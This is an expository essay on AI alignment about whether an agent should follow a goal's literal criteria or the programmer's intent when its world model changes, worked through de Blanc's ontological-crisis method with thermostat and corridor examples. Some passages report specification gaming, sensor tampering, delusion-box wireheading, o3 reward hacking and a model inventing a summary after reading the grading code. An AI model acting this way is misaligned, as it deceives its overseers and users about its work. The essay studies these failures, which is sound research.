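# Inferring a Programmer's Intent from an Underspecified Goal: Literal Criteria or Underlying Motivation

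## The gap between what a programmer writes and what the programmer wants

Programmers who build an AI system to pursue a goal must first express the goal in a form the system can use, such as a formula, a set of labelled examples or an instruction in words. They write this goal specification with particular situations in mind, and it can fit those situations exactly but fit others badly. If the system later comes to model the world in different terms, the specification may no longer refer to anything definite. The system can then either look for new conditions that resemble the literal criteria, meaning the conditions as written, or work from the underlying motivation, meaning the goal the programmer had in writing them. Choosing between these approaches is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

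Writers on alignment have named the gap in several ways. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) distinguishes the "ideal specification", what the designer intended, from the "design specification", what the designer actually implements. For a system that learns from rewards, "specification" covers the reward function, the training environment and the learning algorithm. Yudkowsky's *Intended goal* (2015) defines an intended goal as the intuitive intention in a programmer's mind when giving an AI some formal directive. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmer wants worthwhile happiness, but the formula reaches its maximum when tiny molecular smiley-faces fill the universe. The definition allows the intention to be pre-verbal, so the underlying motivation need not be a better specification that the programmer could have written with more time.

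Much of the theory assumes that goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for states that the agent should prefer. The agent predicts where its actions lead and picks the ones with the best expected number. For this it needs a model of the world, and the set of things and states in the model is its ontology. A simple chess program has an ontology of pieces, squares and whose turn it is. If $O$ is the set of states in an ontology, a utility function is a mapping

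$$U: O \to \mathbb{R}$$

and it assigns numbers to the states in $O$ and to nothing else.

A goal is underspecified when its specification fits several goals that agree on the cases considered but differ on others. In machine learning, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the word in a related sense, for training procedures that can return many predictors with equal accuracy on test data from the training domain. These predictors behaved very differently from one another once in use, in fields from computer vision to medical genomics. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to goals that all fit the specification on the training data but differ on new data.

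Some of these gaps don't need filling. *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026) distinguishes details the speaker is indifferent to from details about which the speaker has an unstated, perhaps only implicit, preference. A programmer who asks for a warm office may not care which radiator heats it, but probably does care whether the windows still open and didn't think to mention it.

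### A room at 21 °C

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. To add a motive, suppose the region is an office and the programmer wants the people in it to be comfortable. The programmer chooses 21 °C, or 294 kelvins.

To turn this into a utility function the programmer uses the textbook link between temperature and motion. As NIST's *Kelvin* explains (NIST is the US standards institute), absolute temperature gives information about the average energy of motion of a thing's atoms and molecules. For the simplest collections of particles the average is $\tfrac{3}{2}k_BT$, where $k_B$, the Boltzmann constant, is $1.380649 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 294 kelvins that comes to about $6.1 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per atom.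 So the programmer writes

$$U(s) = -\left|\,\bar{E}(s) - 6.1 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}\,\right|$$

where $\bar{E}(s)$ is the mean kinetic energy of the atoms in the room when the world is in state $s$. The function is zero, its highest value, at 21 °C and falls off on either side.

People appear nowhere in this formula. In the cases that the programmer pictured, that makes no difference:

| State of the room | Mean atomic motion | People in the room |
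|---|---|---|
| Winter morning, heating off, 12 °C | Too low | Cold |
| Heating on, desk work, 21 °C | On target | Comfortable |
| Summer afternoon, 30 °C | Too high | Hot |
| Movers in thick overalls carrying furniture, 21 °C | On target | Hot |

An agent that learned only the first three rows could not tell whether the programmer wanted a certain level of atomic motion or comfortable people. The ordinary case of the movers distinguishes the two goals. HSE's *Thermal comfort*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that air temperature alone is not a valid indicator of a comfortable workplace. It lists five other factors: radiant heat, air movement, humidity, clothing and work rate. Its suggested minimum for workrooms is usually 16 °C, but 13 °C where the work is strenuous. Strong sun through a window or a draught across a desk would also distinguish the two goals.

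The physics is the same in all four rows. With the movers in the room, the formula still has a definite value, and it is the best possible one. The only problem is that the people are too hot. An agent could follow the formula to the letter here, and anyone could check that it had.

### What a change of ontology takes away

Suppose the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. De Blanc points out that atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental objects in the quantum picture, so the new ontology may not refer to them. The agent's utility function was defined over the old states and is undefined for the new ones. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

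Physicists went on using thermometers after 1925, and quantum physics has a good concept of temperature. But the programmer wrote the formula in terms of the mean kinetic energy of atoms, and in quantum physics that quantity is no longer a stand-in for temperature, even if the agent manages to find the atoms.

In classical physics, the average kinetic energy of an atomic nucleus depends only on temperature, but in quantum physics it also depends on the forces that hold the nucleus in place. In *Kinetic energy of protons in ice Ih and water*, Ramírez and Herrero (2011) simulated liquid water at 270 kelvins, just below freezing, and found that its hydrogen nuclei have an average kinetic energy of 14.28 kilojoules per mole. The classical formula gives about 3.4 at that temperature, and would give 14.28 only at roughly 870 °C. Most of the energy comes from vibrations inside the molecule, which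 stay in their lowest state at these temperatures, so heating or cooling the water hardly changes it. Matter keeps some of this "zero-point motion" even at absolute zero, and NIST notes that it does not count towards temperature.

The phrase "mean atomic motion at this level" could now refer to at least two quantities: the total kinetic energy of the nuclei, including zero-point motion, or only the part due to heat. In the old ontology these were one quantity, so the programmer had no reason to choose between them. An agent that uses the total will treat a glass of cold water as very hot and try to cool the room. The part due to heat is obviously the better choice, but only because we know what people use temperature for, and the formula doesn't include that knowledge.

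A change of ontology therefore forces a decision that the case of the movers did not. An agent in doubt about the movers can always compute the formula as written. After the ontology changes, there is no longer a formula as written to compute, so the agent has to choose among candidate replacements.

The agent also cannot avoid the decision by leaving the formula alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers agents that learn their own model of the environment and must find in it the objects that their utility function describes. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching its environment for something that does. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes a system trained to produce diamond, with outcomes labelled by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a nuclear model whose basic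 objects are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms. It may find no carbon in this model and become indifferent between all the outcomes there. Its actions would then depend only on the tiny probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist.

The argument applies only to agents that can replace their ontology, and a designer could build one that cannot. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* describes such an agent, whose every hypothesis is about a universe of classical atoms. If it saw the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that an enormous computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and feeding it the output. Its utility function would still apply, but to a universe that does not exist, so preventing the agent from replacing its ontology hardly solves the problem.

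New physics may also be the least likely cause of the problem. According to the same entry, it will probably start much earlier, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. A heating controller that stops tracking particles and starts modelling air currents and warm surfaces has changed its ontology in the relevant sense without discovering anything new about matter.

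### Two questions the agent can ask

When an agent's ontology changes and its written criteria no longer fit, it can look for the conditions in the new ontology that most resemble the written ones. It needs only the specification and its old and new models to do this. De Blanc's method works this way: it matches states of the new model to the states of the old one that behave most like them. In the office, a good answer would be to hold the part of the atomic motion that is due to heat at the level that corresponds to 21 °C. The agent would then keep the office at the same temperature as before, which is still too hot for the movers.

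The agent can instead ask what the programmer was trying to achieve. This is a question about a person, so comparing physical models won't answer it. The agent needs evidence about what the programmer knew, which cases the programmer had in mind and why people heat offices. If it concludes that the aim was comfort, it has a reason to prefer the heat-related reading of the formula and to turn the radiators down when the movers arrive.

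In the quantum case alone, both questions can lead to the same thermostat setting, but they are still different questions, and an agent that asks about purpose may guess the wrong one. A programmer who wanted to protect a piano could have written the same formula. An agent that guessed "comfort" and let the temperature drop for the movers would be wrong, and following the literal criteria would have protected the piano better.

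### Three failures that look alike

When an AI system does something its programmer did not want, people tend to say that it "took the instruction too literally". That phrase covers at least three different faults: the specification omits something, the system misunderstands what the programmer intended, or the system understands the intention but does not act on it.

If anyone is at fault for an omission, it is the programmer. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily leave one of these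 out. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why omissions do so much damage: a system that optimises a function of some variables will often push the variables left out of it to extreme values. The heating agent might seal every vent, because fresh air disturbs the temperature and the formula gives stuffiness no weight.

*AM-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents tasks in which some of the information was missing or ambiguous. When that information was a constraint on how to do the work, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points compared with full instructions, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. When the goal itself was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, in part because some agents stopped to ask. Work done with missing constraints can therefore look finished even when it violates them, while an unclear goal tends to leave the work unfinished. Some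 of the missing constraints may have been impossible to guess, so the 73-point drop measures the effect of omitting constraints, not how badly agents infer them.

Misreading happens when the system learns the wrong thing from a specification that may contain no mistake. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a classifier meant to spot tanks among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to detect brightness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

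The line between misreading and omission is not sharp. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say that failures like the coin agent's can occur "even when the specification is correct", while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes them to an underspecified specification. The two papers disagree mostly about what counts as part of the specification. A reward for touching the coin is correct wherever the coin lies, but the training levels, which on a broad view are also part of the specification, included no case from which the agent could have learned that the coin's position didn't matter.

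A system can also work out the intention without being motivated to follow it. Soares compares this to people, who understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction but do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. In an AI system, this fault would remain even if the specification were complete and the system understood it perfectly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar case, in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked whether its plan to cheat on a programming task adhered to the user's intention and answered "no" ten times out of ten.

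A model's behaviour alone often does not show which fault caused it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of tasks that included summarising an article whose file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw the empty file, read the grading code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. The grading code certainly omitted something, but the model may also have thought the user wanted an answer for everything, or it may have known that the user did not want an invented summary. Every frontier model in the study exploited its specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. However, the study counts any unintended action that scores well, whatever its cause, so its rates show that the gap between specification and intention persists, but not how much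 of it comes from each fault.

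## Carrying the literal criteria into a new picture of the world

An agent that keeps its written criteria when its ontology changes needs something in the new ontology to apply them to. A designer can try to avoid this problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which keep the same form whatever the agent learns, or by building an agent that cannot change its ontology. If neither works, the agent has to translate its utility function, and de Blanc's 2011 paper gives a method for this.

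### Goals about sensory inputs

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, has a goal about its inputs. At each time step $t$ it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The reward is simply a number that arrives through an input channel. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, so it considers every program that could be turning its actions into its percepts. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which favours short programs, and the weights then shift towards the programs that predict the percepts well. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected value of

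$$\sum_{t} \gamma_t\, r_t$$

where the $\gamma_t$ are fixed discount weights with a finite total. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent gets a higher expected reward over all computable environments weighted in this way. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is not computable. It serves as a limiting case for reasoning about agents that people could build.

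A goal like AIXI's still applies after any change of ontology. In the office, the programmer could wire a digital thermometer to the heating agent and reward the agent for readings of 21. The reading would still be a number on a wire whether the room turned out to consist of classical atoms, quantum fields or something else.

De Blanc considers and rejects this solution. People build agents for the changes they will make in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent that pursues the signal may tamper with whatever produces it. The heating agent could seal its thermometer in a small box kept at 21 °C and let the office freeze, and every reading would still satisfy the written criterion.

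*Model-based Utility Functions* sets out an argument by the researchers Ring and Orseau that agents of this kind would do such things deliberately. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that replaces the agent's observations with any others the agent chooses. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, let the highest possible reward be 1, and let $r < 1$ be the average reward the agent expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The box is therefore the better choice whenever

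$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8, the agent uses the box once it is more than about 83% sure the box exists. If the box does exist, the agent can become arbitrarily sure of this by exploring. The argument isn't a complete proof, but it doesn't depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting programs.

Removing the reward channel may not be enough to solve the problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI to utility functions over entire histories of actions and percepts, partly because a user might then specify the agent's goal directly. But such a function still depends only on what the agent sees and does. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* makes this objection to an earlier proposal of the same type, arguing that an agent can still gain by corrupting its view of the world.

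That is true of a utility function that takes observations at face value, but a function of the history can also use them as evidence. In the proposal of *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$, and then computes

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states. Its author, Bill Hibbard, cares about the happiness of some dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen, and judges it from a mental model of them. Someone with that motive wants to avoid delusions, because they would make the model inaccurate. A heating agent built this way would remember boxing up its thermometer, and would stop treating the readings as evidence about the office. However, its utility function $u_q$ now refers to the contents of a model that it has learned, so a change in the model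 can leave the goal undefined again.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* takes a middle course. It defines states of the world by their observable consequences, so two states are the same if no course of action could distinguish them, even statistically. Any model that predicts observations also determines which of these states the world is in, so a reward defined on them applies in every ontology without translation. The paper proves that for each such reward, some experiment gives an estimate, correct on average, of its value when the experiment began.

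The agent need not perform that experiment often. The article describes a hypothetical agent that uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a shuttered box. Opening the shutter reveals the metal but also ruins its shape, so the agent mostly keeps the shutter closed. An agent that wanted to see paperclips would have no reason to do that. The drawback is that the programmer has to specify in advance which experiment measures the goal, and a programmer who has written a formula about atoms hasn't done so.

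### An agent that can only believe in atoms

A designer could instead keep the goal about the outside world and fix the terms in which the agent models it. De Blanc gives this option one sentence, saying that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained topics in AI alignment, works through an example in which the agent has unlimited computing power. In that example, fixing the ontology causes a bigger problem than limiting the agent's power.

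Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes the task of writing a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an impossibly large but finite computer. It uses Soares's measure of diamond, in which the utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Diamond has a precise definition, whereas a failure to specify happiness or fairness might show only that human values are complicated. A simplified version of the task also puts the agent's computer beyond the reach of ordinary physics and leaves out other agents like it, so the main remaining difficulty is linking "diamond" to the agent's model of the world.

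AIXI itself can't serve as the starting point because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and a designer knows only the meaning of their inputs and outputs. A program that predicts the agent's webcam perfectly may well contain a representation of the world's diamonds, but there is no general rule for finding it. In Arbital's most extreme case, the program predicts well because it simulates a universe in which a civilisation evolves and starts making the predictions. A diamond-counting function would have to find that civilisation and then its concept of diamond. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't solve the problem either, because it could build a device that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

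So the designer builds AIXI-atomic, an agent whose only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, all written in one format. Each carbon atom might appear as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A fixed rule connects each simulated universe to the agent's webcam, and the agent shifts its probabilities towards the universes that correctly predict the webcam's output. To evaluate an action, it counts the type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbours in each universe, weights the counts by probability and adds them up. It takes the action with the highest total. The designer can read every hypothesis, and "diamond" has the same meaning in all of them.

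In a quantum world, none of these hypotheses is true. Like the agent in the LessWrong entry, AIXI-atomic therefore settles on the hypothesis that a giant classical computer is simulating quantum physics, and it tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Under this hypothesis, a real diamond is a pattern in the computer's memory, so it doesn't count towards the total. Arbital says it is not obvious what the agent would then do.

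Letting the agent believe in quantum physics while keeping its utility function produces Soares's diamond-making system, and a little algebra shows how badly that can go wrong. Suppose the function returns a constant $c$ for any universe in which it finds no fundamental carbon atoms, and the agent gives a tiny probability $p$ to universes that do have them. If its actions don't affect $p$, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

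$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = (1-p)\,c + p\;\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{atoms}} \mid a]$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the second determines which action the agent chooses, however small $p$ is. Suppose $p = 10^{-15}$, and one action makes a billion tonnes of ordinary diamond while another destroys it all. If the destructive action would lead to one more bonded atom in the atomic universes, the agent chooses it. Arbital points out that ignoring the quantum universes leads to the same behaviour as giving them zero probability, and in that sense AIXI-atomic cares only about fundamental carbon. Such an agent could still be active and harmful, gathering a great deal of matter and energy to pursue the remote chance that something it does will count toward its goal.

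The programmer specified carbon atoms as fundamental only because their physics had nothing smaller, not because they wanted fundamental carbon. AIXI-atomic follows the literal criteria perfectly, so fundamental carbon becomes its whole goal. I don't think anyone would defend this result, which is why few people propose a fixed ontology for an agent that is supposed to learn physics. A designer today could specify quantum fields instead of atoms, but people have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and there may be something beneath them too.

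Common sense suggests the agent should decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of producing this behaviour the utility rebinding problem, and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's paper contains a formula, though for much simpler worlds than ours.

### Matching one model to another

De Blanc works with finite state models. Such a model has a limited number $n$ of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent performs an action $x$, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensory signal. Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely:

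- A transition matrix $T^x$ for each action. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the world moves to state $i$ if it is in state $j$ and the agent does $x$.
- An output matrix $A$. The entry in row $k$ and column $j$ is the probability that the agent receives signal $k$ in state $j$.

The subscript 0 marks the old ontology $O_0$ and the subscript 1 the new ontology $O_1$. The old utility function $U$ gives numbers to old states, so the agent needs a translation map $\phi$ that takes each new state to an old one. The map is stochastic: it can send a new state partly to one old state and partly to another. It therefore takes the form of a matrix in which $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability with which new state $j$ counts as old state $i$. The new utility function is $U \circ \phi$, which means "apply $\phi$, then $U$", averaged over the probabilities:

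$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, so renaming the states should make no difference. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to an exact match. De Blanc includes the last requirement because both models describe the same reality and should therefore resemble each other.

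To measure closeness, he adds a second map, from old states to new, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. The agent can now use either model to imitate the other. To imitate the new model, it translates a new state into the old model with $\phi$, predicts the effect of an action $x$ there, and translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If the maps are good, this combined prediction, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, will be close to the new model's prediction, $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

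The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two are equal, and infinite when $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

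The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, so the matrix sizes don't match. The version here follows de Blanc's prose description.

In practice, an agent might assign probabilities to many ontologies. The programmer would write the utility function for one of them, and the method would translate it into the others before the agent started running. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only this class of models, and takes too much computation for large ones.

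### A corridor with a fifth place

His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four places in a row, and it can move left or right. If it tries to walk through an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U$ is 1 for place four and 0 for the others. The whole model fits in a small table:

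| Old place | Moving left leads to | Moving right leads to | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | Place 1 | Place 2 | Left end |
| Place 2 | Place 1 | Place 3 | Neither end |
| Place 3 | Place 2 | Place 4 | Neither end |
| Place 4 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Right end |

The transitions and outputs are deterministic, so every column of their matrices has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The new matrices follow the same pattern, with one more place in the middle.

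De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. This can get stuck, and it did find several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave the following $\phi$, where each row of the table is one column of the matrix:

| $\phi$ | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
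| New place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New place 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| New place 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New place 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map in the other direction, laid out in the same way, was

| $\phi^{-1}$ | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
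| Old place 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

$\phi$ maps the two ends to the two old ends, maps places two and four to old places two and three, and splits the middle place about evenly between old places two and three.

A four-place model can't reproduce a five-place one perfectly. In the new model, moving right from the middle place should take the agent to place four. In the old model, the agent's starting position corresponds to place two or place three with about equal probability, so the move takes it to place three or the right end. Translating the result back gives place four a probability of only about 0.36 ($0.503 \times 0.715$) and the right end about 0.50. De Blanc's observation that going from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state is true at the ends and roughly true for the old places two and three, which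 return to themselves about 85% of the time. The new middle place returns to itself only 28% of the time, less often than to either of its neighbours.

These errors don't affect the agent's goal, because they lie in the middle of the corridor and the goal is at the end. Multiplying out $U \circ \phi$ gives a utility of 1 for the fifth place and 0 for the other four. The agent therefore walks to the new right end, as de Blanc thought it intuitively should.

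### A door or a socket

He also mentions the possibility that the agent should stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than expected. He says this answer stretches plausibility a bit. For some programmers, it would be the obvious one.

Suppose two programmers each have a floor plan that shows a corridor with four places. One wants the robot to stand at the right end, where it can open a door for visitors. The other wants it to recharge at a socket three steps from the left wall, which on the plan is also the right end. Given what they know, both are right to write the same utility function. But the corridor turns out to have five places, so the door and the socket are in different places.

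| New place | What the agent sees | Old place under $\phi$ | $U \circ \phi$ | Wanted for the door | Wanted for the socket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left end | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 2 | Neither end | 2 | 0 | No | No |
| 3 | Neither end | 2 or 3 | 0 | No | No |
| 4 | Neither end | 3 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Right end | 4 | 1 | Yes | No |

The method sends both robots to place five, so one arrives at the door and the other stands a step away from its socket until its battery runs out.

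The method picks place five because of what the agent can see. To send the robot to place four, $\phi$ would have to treat that place as the old right end. The old model would then predict that the agent sees "right end" there, while in the new model it certainly sees "neither". Because the prediction rules out what the agent actually sees, the divergence is infinite, and the method can never accept this map. This is a sensible way to match places by whether the agent sees an end wall there, but it is unrelated to where the electrician put the socket.

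A better measure of similarity wouldn't solve this. De Blanc's method chooses $\phi$ from the transition and output matrices alone, without using $U$. The matrices and $U$ are the same for both programmers, so any procedure that uses only the two models and the written utility function must give both programmers the same result. If it picks a single place, it will fail at least one of them. To do better, it would need some further fact, such as the reason for the robot's errand.

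Goals that refer to experiments have this problem too, though they make the choice explicit. "Look for the right-hand wall" and "walk left and count the steps until you reach the wall" are both experiments of the kind that *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* allows, and both make sense in either corridor. In the four-place corridor they always give the same answer about whether the robot is in the right spot, but a programmer would still have to decide which one to write down.

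### Concepts that are sure to translate

Some concepts are guaranteed to carry over from one model to another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about some observable things, such as two parts of a physical system, but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities in the models that nobody observes directly. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's is. A translation map needs this guarantee because it has to work out the old quantity from the new ones.

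The guarantee holds exactly when the first agent's variable meets two conditions. First, the two parts must be independent of each other once the variable's value is known, which means the variable accounts for everything they have in common. Second, either part alone must be enough to work out that value. The guarantee follows because any other variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common must carry all the information they share, and that information includes the first agent's variable. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

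Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Widely separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so any chunk is enough to determine it, and given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are independent. This helps explain why temperature carried over to quantum physics when "mean kinetic energy of the atoms" did not. It should also make it easier for a heating agent to keep to its literal criteria, at least when the air in the room is all at one temperature. In a room with a hot radiator and a cold window, different chunks of air have different temperatures.

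The theorem doesn't apply to the corridor, because the two models make different predictions there. After three moves right from the left end, the old model predicts a view of the right-hand wall and the new one does not. The theorem also doesn't identify the concept a programmer had in mind, so a temperature goal that translated perfectly would still leave the movers too hot.

### Staircases and preferences about preferences

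Even when the map between ontologies is beyond dispute, $U \circ \phi$ may be the wrong utility function. Suppose an agent believes that it lives on a track with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is simply its position, so it wants to get as far along as it can. It then learns to distinguish a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and each old position turns out to be a block of ten new ones. The natural map rounds down, $\phi(y) = \lfloor y/10 \rfloor$, and the translated utility is

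$$U(\phi(y)) = \lfloor y/10 \rfloor$$

This is a staircase, so the agent is indifferent between positions 90 and 99, although it wanted to go as far as possible, and it puts great weight on the single step from 89 to 90. It prefers a coin toss between 80 and 90 to a certain 89, because the coin toss is worth 8.5 on average and the certain 89 is worth only 8. An agent with the smooth utility $y/10$ would take the certain 89, which it values at 8.9.

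The same thing happens when someone stores a picture with too few pixels and a sloping line comes out jagged. The remedy is also similar. The agent starts with a prior over utility functions, which is a judgement of how plausible each one is before it looks at the particular case. It then picks the most plausible function $U'$ whose average over each block equals the old utility of that block, instead of copying the old value to every position in the block. If the prior favours smooth functions, the answer will be a slope. The function $y/10$ averages $x + 0.45$ over block $x$, so 0.45 must be subtracted everywhere to meet the averaging condition. Subtracting a constant changes none of the agent's choices.

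De Blanc's $\phi$ is stochastic, so it need not produce a staircase. In his corridor example, if the four old places had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new places would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, because the middle place takes half its value from each neighbour. But this slope is a by-product of matching predictions, and the method does not require it. The long track may also change the size of a time step. If one action now moves the agent by one position out of a hundred, it takes ten actions to cover a distance that the old model covered in one, and de Blanc lists time steps of different sizes among the cases that his algorithm does not handle.

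Whether the slope is an improvement depends on why the programmer wanted the agent far along the track. If there is a fire at position 0, every step away from it helps, and the slope is right. If the last block is a loading bay where any spot will do, the staircase describes the top of the track better, and an agent that goes on to position 99 wastes time.

The prior expresses what could be called "meta-preferences", or preferences about which preferences to have. One could be smoothness, meaning that states a single action apart should have similar utilities. Another could be symmetry, meaning that the agent ignores differences that don't affect how its actions work. A third is simplicity, and *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* suggests something like it, choosing the extension of a reward with the shortest description. It also says that de Blanc's map probably does not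 respect a constraint that any extension should obey: a state that no experiment can distinguish from a fifty-fifty mixture of two others should get the average of their rewards.

A programmer can't leave all this to mathematics. Suppose the programmer has made a robot cautious about gambling with one resource, and the robot later discovers another resource that nobody had thought of. It has no reason to be cautious with the new one unless its meta-preferences, or something it learns about how the two resources are related, give it one. The programmer therefore has to provide good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function, and needs some idea of what the caution was for to do so.

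A prior also cannot help the robot that needs the socket. If the map treats the middle place as the old place two, the averaging condition fixes the utility of place five at 1 and that of place four at 0, regardless of the prior. Without the map, a preference for simplicity would presumably still favour "at the right end" over "three steps from the left wall" for both programmers.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a translation between ontologies that depends on a person's beliefs. Their system learns from the person's feedback rather than from a written formula. They represent the person's ontology as a list of features, such as "the hand is grasping the ball", and assume that the person values an outcome by adding up the values of its features. The person judges by the features they believe are present, and those beliefs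 may be wrong. In one early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to hold a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A system with a model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping. The translation therefore has to map the system's features to the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs, whereas de Blanc's only has to fit the two models of the world.

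Applied to the corridor, their approach shows what information is missing, though it doesn't supply the answer. Both programmers believed the corridor had four places, and in each of them the features "at the right end" and "three steps from the left wall" are either both present or both absent. Their approval of place four shows that the two features are worth 1 together, but not how much each is worth. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the cases they judge linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur. Here, it would be enough to have each programmer judge the places in a drawing of a five-place corridor.

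### Is it too early for an algorithm?

Some readers of de Blanc's paper thought he was asking the wrong sort of question. They argued that choosing an ontology and moving from one to another raise so many hard philosophical problems that the search for a specific algorithm is doomed, or at least premature. De Blanc partly agrees. He says he aimed to open the subject, and he suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since an agent meant to serve human values might need to know this.

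Another objection is that the agent will rarely need to construct a map, because the evidence that leads to a new ontology usually shows how it relates to the old one. Physicists who adopted special relativity did not have to search for a correspondence between old and new velocities, because the theory included rules for combining velocities and for turning accelerations into them. A robot that discovers the fifth place by walking the corridor will likewise learn where that place is. This seems right to me, and it removes much of the need for hill climbing. It does not solve the problem of the socket, because a correct account of how the two corridors relate does not include the purpose of the errand.

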